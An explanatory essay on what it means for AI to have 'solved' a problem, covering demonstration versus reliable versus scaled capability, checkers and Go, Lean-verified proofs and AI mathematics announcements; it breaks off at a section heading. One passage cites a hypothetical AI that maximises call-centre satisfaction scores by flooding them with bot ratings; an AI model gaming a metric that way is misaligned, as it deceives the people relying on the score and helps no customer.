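# What "solved" means for AI capabilities: demonstrated, working under constraints, or deployed at scale

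## What do people mean when they say AI has solved a problem?

When people say that artificial intelligence (AI) has "solved" a problem, they may mean that a system did the task once, does it dependably under set conditions, or does it wherever people need it done. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, called self-driving cars "essentially a solved problem" at Davos in January 2026, according to a transcript published by the World Economic Forum. Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, said in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that coding is solved "for the kinds of coding that I do". Both men made a capability claim, a statement that an AI system can do a certain task, with or without stated conditions. Only Cherny stated a condition, so different evidence would count against each claim.

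### Basic vocabulary

A model is a computer program that turns inputs such as text or images into outputs, and most current models learned to do this from data. People rarely use a model on its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on over 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. It might open a web page, fill in a form and check the result, whereas a plain chatbot would give one answer.

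Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is a success rate, the share of attempts that meet the success criterion. It measures average-case performance, which is how a system does across all attempts. Worst-case performance is how the system does on the inputs it handles worst, and it can be bad even when the average is good. Suppose two programs each get 98 of every 100 invoices right, but one makes errors at random and the other fails on every invoice in a foreign currency. A firm with many foreign suppliers could tolerate the random errors but would have no use for the second program.

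Engineers often count high success rates in nines. Each nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Over a thousand attempts, those rates mean 100, 10 and 1 failures. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points but removes nine out of ten remaining failures.

Researchers use the word "capability" in different ways. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter philosophical account, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this account, one success does not establish a capability. The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (a success that shows it). Everyday talk is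 much looser, so it helps to sort claims by how much the speaker is asserting.

### Three levels of claim

Someone who calls a capability *demonstrated* is claiming that the system has done the task at least once, under conditions chosen by whoever ran the demonstration. One genuine success is enough to prove this claim, and later failures don't disprove it.

Calling a capability *constrained* means claiming that the system does the task at a known success rate within stated limits on inputs, location, resources or human help. A single attempt can't prove or refute this claim, so someone has to make many attempts within those limits and count the failures.

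*Deployed at scale* means that the system does the task in ordinary use, for a large share of the people and situations the claim is about. Anyone making this claim should say what total the share is measured against, because ten thousand customers may be most of the firms in one country's trade but only a tiny fraction of firms worldwide.

A hypothetical company sells software that reads and pays invoices. It publishes a video in which the software opens an invoice, finds the amount and account number, and sends the money. The video is genuine, so the capability has been demonstrated. But the video doesn't show how reliable the software is. The company could have made the same video with software that succeeds once in twenty tries or software that fails once in a thousand.

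Next, the software works under constraints. A single firm uses it only for invoices on the firm's own standard form, and a clerk handles those in any other layout. The firm receives 1,000 standard invoices a month, and its accountant checks every payment against the books, so the firm knows the error rate. The software gets 98% right, which leaves 20 wrong payments a month, few enough for the clerk to find and reverse.

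Then ten thousand firms buy the software, and each uses it to process 1,000 invoices a month, in every kind of form. The 98% figure came from one form at one firm, so there is no good reason to expect it to hold for all of them. If it did, the ten million invoices would produce 200,000 wrong payments a month. Suppose instead that the software gets 98% right only on the 70% of invoices that look much like the standard form, and 90% right on the rest, which are handwritten bills, crooked scans, credit notes and invoices in foreign currencies. The overall success rate would then be 95.6%, with 440,000 wrong payments a month. The standard-looking invoices would account for 140,000 of these and the other 30% of invoices for 300,000, more than two thirds of the total.

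The average firm now has 44 wrong payments a month, compared with 20 at the test firm, and a firm that handles only odd forms has 100. Whether a firm can tolerate this depends a good deal on whether it kept the clerk. A bank or regulator has to deal with the total, which would be 10,000 wrong payments a month even with three nines on every kind of form. Getting the total back to 20 would require a failure rate of two in a million, which is between five and six nines.

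### Which inferences fail

A constrained claim contains a demonstrated one, because anyone who has measured a 98% success rate has also seen successes. The reverse inference is not safe. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) make it a rule that a demonstration does not establish how often a system succeeds. They allow that one completed run can be valuable evidence of feasibility. It is poor evidence about rare failures, because a single run will almost never contain one.

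Failures are also hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues point out that results depend heavily on the particular test examples and on the prompt, the instruction a person gives the model. A failed attempt may therefore reflect a bad prompt, and it is difficult to prove that a system *cannot* do something. A screenshot of a chatbot's mistake shows that it can fail, but isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

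When systems that worked under constraints fail in wide use, it is mainly because the inputs have changed. Systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap". *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) attributes this gap to limited time and money for testing. An organisation's tests cover only some of the tasks a system will face, so in use it will very probably meet combinations of demands that nobody tested. In the invoice example, the 98% was a correct measurement, but the tests did not cover combinations such as a handwritten bill in a foreign currency.

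Adoption can also be slow for reasons that have little to do with how good a system is. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks treats a solid laboratory demonstration and mass adoption as separate stages with separate time scales. He estimates that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to spread, because firms wait to see how others fare or do not want to change how they work. His example is Linux, the free operating system begun in 1991. By his account, every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Brooks has long been sceptical about fast adoption, and chatbots have spread far more quickly than his 20 years. Still, low use of a system does not show that it fails to work.

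Mass use also doesn't show that a system is reliable. Zhu and Cai treat a product's availability as evidence only that a company released it. Chatbots are the clearest example. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and also that general-purpose AI was prone to basic errors of fact and logic. People still found the systems useful, presumably because in many uses a wrong answer is acceptable or there is time to check it.

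Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, have an enormous audience. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, in a study for the New York Times the start-up Oumi tested 4,326 searches and found 85% of the summaries correct when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. The higher figure is barely "one nine" of reliability, or 90%. Google replied that the study had "serious holes", and TechSpot noted that Oumi used AI tools to grade the summaries, which may add errors.

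Journalists then turned the rate into different counts. TechSpot arrived at more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, or about 500 billion a year, which is a tenth of Google's roughly 5 trillion yearly searches. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gave 225 billion a year. That is half of 9% of all searches, which would fit if a summary appeared on about every other search. Both counts also assume that a rate measured on benchmark questions holds for everything people type into Google, which is like assuming that the 98% for one form holds for every form. The order of magnitude is probably right. The factor of two between the counts comes from assumptions about use, so a better test of accuracy would not remove it.

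Records from real use can mislead in a less obvious way. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses automated driving, where companies report crashes and disengagements (when the automated driving stops and a person takes control). The paper warns that fewer reported events do not necessarily mean a safer system. Someone must first establish how the events relate to the ability being judged. Similarly, a firm may report few wrong payments because its software is excellent or because it has stopped checking for errors.

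Technologies don't always reach the three levels in order. Chatbots reached mass use without the dependable success rate that one might expect to come first. Conversely, a solution can be complete though hardly anyone needs it, as with a perfect checkers player. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta finished computing a way to play checkers that never loses. That makes the game provably solved, the strictest category in an older division into publicly, practically and provably solved.

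### The parts of a claim

A capability claim that another person could check has eight parts. For the invoice software at the single firm, they might read as follows.

| Part | Invoice software at one firm |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1 of the payment program, with the model and tools supplied with it |
| Range of tasks | Paying supplier invoices; no refunds and no disputes |
| Conditions | The firm's standard form, in English, from known suppliers |
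| Human help | A clerk handles all other forms; nobody corrects a counted payment before it goes out |
| Cost and time | Ten cents and under a minute per invoice |
| Success criterion | The right amount reaches the right account, once, by the due date |
| Rate | 98% |
| Evidence | 1,000 invoices in one month, each checked by the firm's accountant |

"AI can pay invoices" leaves out nearly all of this, including the system used, which matters more than it seems to. Zhu and Cai argue that a reported result belongs to a whole configuration, *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), where *M* is the model, *H* is the harness (the surrounding software that supplies instructions, memory, tools and retries), *E* is the environment in which the system acts, and *U* is the user or institution that hands over the task. They cite SWE-agent, a programming agent whose designers gave the model commands and feedback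 suited to it, and conclude that a redesigned interface can change what the same class of model accomplishes. A buyer who gets the same model in a different harness therefore can't assume it will achieve the published rate.

Zhu and Cai warn against treating every human intervention as proof that a system is not really an agent, and against treating a takeover button as proof that people are in control. Stating what people did and how often avoids both mistakes. If the clerk in the example reviewed each payment before it went out, the 98% would measure how well the software and the clerk did together.

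A claim that AI has solved a problem should include the cost and time required, because many current models do better when they can compute for longer before answering. Bengio and colleagues note that the effective capabilities of such models can rise after their developers finish building them, because someone spends more on each answer. A success rate achieved at ten cents an invoice is therefore a different result from the same rate achieved at ten dollars an invoice.

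Whether an AI has solved a problem can depend on how success is defined. In *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges*, Richard Socher imagines a company that tells an AI to maximise customer satisfaction scores at its call centre. The AI sends in a million bots to give top ratings, which raises the score without helping any customer. The test of AI Overviews provides a real and less obvious example. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But The Decoder reports that, among the correct answers, the share that readers could not verify through the linked sources also rose, from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of answers that were both correct and supported by the links fell from about 54% to about 40%. Either criterion is reasonable, but a headline that calls the newer version "more accurate" reflects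 only the first.

Zhu and Cai say that companies' own announcements tend to lack complete denominators, among other things. A company may report its successes without saying how many attempts it made. Without that number, a reader cannot tell a success rate from a selection of good runs, so a claim that seems to show a system working under constraints shows only that the capability has been demonstrated.

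People also understate what AI has solved. They often stop calling a task "AI" once machines do it routinely, as happened with route planning and reading printed text. This habit is known as the AI effect, and some definitions make it easy to justify. Bengio and colleagues define AI as machine-based systems that can perform tasks that "typically require human intelligence", and a task that machines have done for years no longer typically requires a human. A sceptic who applies that definition literally can always claim that AI has solved nothing, just as an enthusiast can call one filmed payment a solution. These are disagreements about labels, which don't affect whether the software pays 98% of standard invoices correctly.

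## Which problems can be solved once and for all?

A firm has to test its invoice software again whenever a new kind of invoice turns up. For some other problems, people can write down exactly what counts as a solution, and a proof can then cover every case. Board games are the simplest example, and checkers is especially instructive because people called it solved 45 years before anyone proved it.

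### Three ways to solve checkers

In 1962 Robert Nealy, the blind checkers champion of Stamford, Connecticut, lost one game to a program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning. The press reported that computers had solved checkers. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, call this *publicly* solving a game, by which they mean creating the impression in the media that it is solved. Nealy advertised himself as a master but had never got past the class below master, and he made a trivial mistake in the game. A year later he beat the program in a match without losing a game. In 1965 the program lost all eight games it played against the two men then contesting the world championship, four against each.

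The claim persisted after these defeats, and a book published in 1979 still described an improved version of the program as "virtually unbeatable". Because of the claim, AI researchers dismissed checkers as uninteresting and moved to chess, and in 1996 Schaeffer and Lake still considered the belief a major obstacle to research on the game. They worked on checkers themselves, so they had an interest in saying this, but Samuel agreed that the claim was false and apologised for the trouble it had caused.

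*Practically* solving a game means building a program that plays better than any human, though not perfectly. Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta did this with Chinook, which it began in 1989. By 1996 Chinook had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players in the world. Its few losses came when the opponent left the program's library of opening moves early and reached a position where the danger lay more than about 25 single moves ahead, deeper than Chinook usually searched. So its record didn't rule out a line of play that would beat it every time.

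A game is *provably* solved when someone has established the result of perfect play and a strategy that achieves it. The Alberta group did this for checkers in 2007, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

### How much of a game a proof covers

Even proofs differ in how much of a game they cover. In 1994 the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis distinguished three grades of solution, which Schaeffer and Lake adopt.

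| Grade | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weakly solved | The result of perfect play from the start | Hex, on large boards |
| Weakly solved | That result, and a strategy that achieves it from the start | Checkers, since 2007 |
| Strongly solved | The result, and a strategy for reaching it, from every possible position | Tic-tac-toe |

It is possible to prove that the first player in Hex has a winning strategy without finding that strategy. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could put a stone anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction. Since a draw is impossible, the first player must have a winning strategy.

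The second and third grades require the strategy to run on reasonable computing resources. Without this requirement, chess would already count as solved, since a simple program that tries every line of play would find the right result given unlimited time.

Checkers meets the condition, but only for games played from the start. The strategy never loses, but the proof doesn't necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders. Solving the game strongly would mean working out the result of all 500 billion billion positions (5 × 10²⁰). Schaeffer estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) that storing the answers would take about ten times the capacity of the largest supercomputers of the day.

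### The checkers proof

The Alberta group worked on checkers from both the start and the end of the game. At the end, the computers began with every position that has one piece left on the board, where the winner is obvious. They used those results to work out whether each two-piece position led to a win, a loss or a draw, and continued in this way up to ten pieces. The resulting endgame databases gave the exact value of 39 trillion positions.

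A second set of programs searched forward from the opening. Players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly. Once a line of play got down to ten pieces, the programs could look up the answer from the first search.

The forward search could also skip most positions. To show that White can always avoid losing, the team needed only one safe reply to each of the seven opening moves available to Black, who plays first. To show the same for Black, it needed one safe opening move, but had to check that move against all seven of White's replies. At every later turn, the team again needed only one safe move for the side it was trying to prove could avoid losing, but had to account for every move the opponent could make. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of the positions in the game.

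### Poker and Go

No poker strategy can win every hand, because the cards are random and partly hidden. The best possible strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues, also at Alberta, announced a strategy that comes very close to this for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated that an opponent who knew the strategy and played the best possible reply would gain less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not reliably tell so small an edge from luck, so they called the game "essentially" solved.

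The margin matters because it holds against any possible opponent. A long record of wins gives no such guarantee. Go programs have been stronger than the best human players for years, but nobody has proved what perfect play on the full board looks like. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect in time. Human players could learn the trick and win with it.

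In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks. But when the researchers trained new attackers against the defended programs, the attackers won again, mostly with variations on the same ring. KataGo was strong against the opponents people had measured it against, who were trying to play good Go, but a proof would also have covered opponents who were not.

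### What a computer-checked proof settles

In mathematics, one correct proof solves a problem permanently. The proof doesn't need to be repeated or tested under new conditions. The difficulty is knowing that it is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years reviewing it and said they were "99%" sure.

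Hales responded by producing a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. His proof took about 20 work-years. AI has since made such work much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

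Anthropic wrote that proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so both the statement and the argument are code. Lean translates the argument into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel has little in common with the AI models whose proofs it checks, because the models are statistical while the kernel applies fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another.

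A successful check guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but not that it means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version that uses "natural numbers" instead is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

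A false formal statement does little harm, because it has no valid proof. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the advertised one is worse, because its proof will pass every automatic check. In about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large area of algebra. To know what the code proves, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of them.

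### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. For a number *s* greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

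and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros and found no exception. An engineer would be delighted with such a record, but there are infinitely many zeros, and only a proof can deal with all of them.

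Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which no one could read through. The statement it proves takes one line in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users maintain. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made the problem easier by rewording it.

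The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, which experts had already vetted, and several proof checkers had accepted every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it relies on no extra assumptions.

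There was good reason to use several checkers. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The developers' account in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that it was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. But the release notes from Lean (2026) warn that someone could have combined this bug with a separate one in an outside checker to get a false proof past both. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities therefore also ran two checkers that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof, which leaves very little room for doubt.

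Even so, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute has found no fault in the proof, but is applying different resolution criteria (rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a claim has come true). People now know that the hypothesis is true, but will need longer to understand why. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

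### Proofs about software

A computer program is also exactly defined, so people can prove things about it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse).

Developers normally look for crashes in such libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into exact specifications, then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test programs crash. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never have covered them all. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing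 had missed, including one in an image decoder that only an input of about 64 megabytes would trigger. Claude repaired the faulty code and proved the repaired version safe.

These proofs are as permanent as a theorem, but each covers only what is in its specification. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, they apply to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for one family of processors (RISC-V) and running in a model of the Linux operating system. The proof doesn't cover a 65-megabyte input or rule out an image decoder that never crashes but gets all the colours wrong. A proof can cover correct behaviour too if someone has defined it precisely. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common compression method, conforms to its published standard.

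For most tasks, no such standard exists. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will happen in use. A programmer might prove that invoice software never pays the same invoice number twice, but no one could prove that it never pays a fraudulent invoice, because fraud depends on facts outside the program. Driving has the same difficulty on a much larger scale, since the car's code doesn't determine what other people will do on the road.

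### One problem or a whole kind of problem

Solving one problem permanently doesn't show that anyone can solve the next. The Alberta group's databases apply only to checkers. The number of positions in chess is roughly the square of the number in checkers, and Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum that even attempting to solve chess with his methods would require a breakthrough such as quantum computing.

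AI models are far more general than a checkers database, so it is reasonable to expect a system that helped prove one great conjecture to help with others. This does not establish how often it would succeed or how much human help it would need. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, producing over 250,000 pages. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he had contributed a good deal before then. *Claude face à Riemann*, published on menow.fr, notes that none of this shows that a member of the public could send Claude a similar question and get a proof back.

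One proof would be enough to support the claim that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Showing that AI can prove conjectures of that difficulty would also require a list of conjectures chosen in advance, a count of the attempts and a record of what people contributed. The 123 software libraries come closer to supporting a general claim because the same method worked on many different programs, but that figure counts only the successes.

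## What does a successful demonstration or a top benchmark score show?

One success is enough to show that a task is possible for AI. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to mathematical research.

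A single success is also some evidence about the success rate if someone announced the attempt beforehand. A system that works one time in twenty would probably fail an announced test, so a pass suggests a higher rate. But if the developer can try as often as it likes and show only the best result, a success provides almost no evidence about the rate.

### Several attempts at one task

Researchers who let a system try more than once often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. So

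pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At 20% per attempt, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which makes pass@10 about 89%. A developer could truthfully report either 20% or 89% for the same system. (The chance that all ten attempts succeed is about one in ten million.)

Attempts are often not independent, because a model that misreads a question once may misread it every time. Suppose a model solves an average of 20% of a benchmark's tasks per attempt. If every task is equally hard for it, its pass@10 could be as high as 89%. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 20%, because extra attempts solve no more tasks.

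Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI explained how to estimate pass@*k* fairly in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Putting a measured success rate into the formula above gives a result that is too low on average. They instead make *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts would contain at least one correct one:

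pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If a model gets two out of ten attempts right, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct attempt, so the estimate for pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler formula gives 49%.

Chen's group had models write short programs and checked each program with prepared tests. Their best model solved 37.7% of the problems on the first attempt, and produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them within 100 attempts. A user would still have to find a correct program among the hundred. When the researchers picked the program to which the model assigned the highest probability, without running the tests, it was correct for only 44.5% of the problems. Most of the improvement from allowing 100 attempts therefore depended on a reliable way to identify correct programs.

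### Choosing what to film

A demonstration video usually shows one attempt out of an unknown number. If a robot folds a shirt properly one time in twenty, a crew that films fifty attempts has a 92% chance of recording at least one success, which it could publish unedited.

In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through Silicon Valley to its offices. Tesla wrote in the opening text that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, described the making of the video in 2022 testimony for a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters reported in January 2023 that, according to his testimony, Tesla had chosen the route in advance and mapped it in three dimensions, drivers had taken over during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence when the team tried to show it parking itself. Elluswamy said Tesla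 meant to show what it could build, and that the video did not portray what customers could use at the time.

The video is reasonable evidence that the car could drive that route with that map. It doesn't show how often the car managed the drive, or whether it could have managed an unmapped street. Tesla's report to California's vehicle regulator gives some idea of the success rate. In 2016 its test cars covered 550 miles on the state's public roads, and the automated driving disengaged 182 times, or about once every three miles. If disengagements happened at random at that rate, a ten-mile drive would go without one about one time in 27, so a crew that kept trying could film such a drive within a few weeks.

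Undisclosed help is a different problem from selection. If someone steers a robot from the next room, the video shows that the robot's arms and hands are good enough for the job, but a person is making the decisions. Watching more successful takes would not reveal this. The viewer has to know what people did during the attempt and how much they arranged the room beforehand.

### When a low success rate is good enough

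Some tasks are worth attempting even if the system usually fails. Suppose an attempt costs *g*, checking the answer costs *c*, and a share *p* of the answers are right. If the check is always accurate, each right answer costs (*g* + *c*)/*p* on average. With a success rate of 10%, a $10 attempt and a $1 check, a right answer costs $110, which is worthwhile if the answer is worth thousands of dollars. If each check takes an expert two days and costs $1,000, a right answer costs $10,100.

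Bad checks do more damage when right answers are rare. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. At a success rate of 10%, it will accept 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so almost a third of the accepted answers will be wrong. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt costs only the money spent on it, which is true of a discarded proof but not of driving a car across town, where a failure might kill someone.

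Mathematics suits this approach well because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing a wide range of new results from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release contained 722 manuscripts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt. The results included a method for multiplying large matrices that is faster in principle, and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation.

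OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, which others have counted as 372 problems solved or partly solved. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%. This figure is rough because partial progress also counts, and because each group is a family of related results, which may include a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even half that rate would be an extraordinary achievement on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

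A successful attempt took about three hours of computing on average at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service. If the failed attempts took as long, the model spent about 32 hours of computing for each of the 372 families, which is still far less time than a mathematician would spend on a problem of this kind.

Checking was less uniform. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which doesn't always cover the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but Xena reports that the main result in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The rest of the papers need human readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that once people started reading, OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day, none with Lean code, because a sign error in one had spoiled the other two. OpenAI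 also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and others to correct a statement.

Only three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, but that counts only the errors found in a day, so the number can only go up. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean code will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The papers are also slow to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

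Informal proofs are difficult to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians, and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI first thought that one of the proofs was probably right, but later concluded that it was wrong.

An outsider can't check a proof that the developer keeps private. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that five physicists are holding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. For everyone else, the result is currently an announcement rather than a demonstration like the October manuscripts.

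This time OpenAI gave the number of problems it had tried, which it hadn't done two months earlier. Back then it announced solutions to ten major problems and put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, as Mowshowitz records in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, observed that the company hadn't said how many. The meaning of the $2,000 figure depends on whether there were ten failures or ten thousand.

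Sutherland wants OpenAI to go further and publish the thousands of problems that its model did not solve. This would let other people see where it tends to fail, and might also settle where the problems came from. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some problems were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. A success rate on problems that a model posed is hard to compare with one on problems that people had been trying to solve.

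### Ten "unsolved" problems that had solutions

A year before that release, people at OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough that hadn't happened. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, but most readers would have understood the post to mean that it had produced new proofs, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

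Weil had relied on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, which listed the problems as "open". Bloom explained that the label meant only that he didn't know of a solution. He had collected hundreds of problems from Erdős's writings. He often had to work out what Erdős meant by an ambiguous question (Quanta Magazine, 2026), and he could hardly have read everything written about each problem.

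The search was still useful. It began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one problem and, as he told Scientific American, "it just told me there was a reference". AI tools have since helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column, mostly by finding earlier work. The mistake was to describe finding published proofs in words that suggested the proofs were new.

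AI did solve an open Erdős problem soon after this episode. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved a new version of problem 728. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said the model had done this "more or less autonomously", though he thought the result reflected AI's speed more than the problem's difficulty. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed in May.

When Epoch AI announced a benchmark made from Erdős problems, it pointed out that nobody knew how many people had tried AI on the problems, or which problems they had tried. Its benchmark is a fixed list of 68 formally stated problems, and a program checks the proofs. Because the list is public, the problems a model fails to solve count too.

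### Why a top score can mislead

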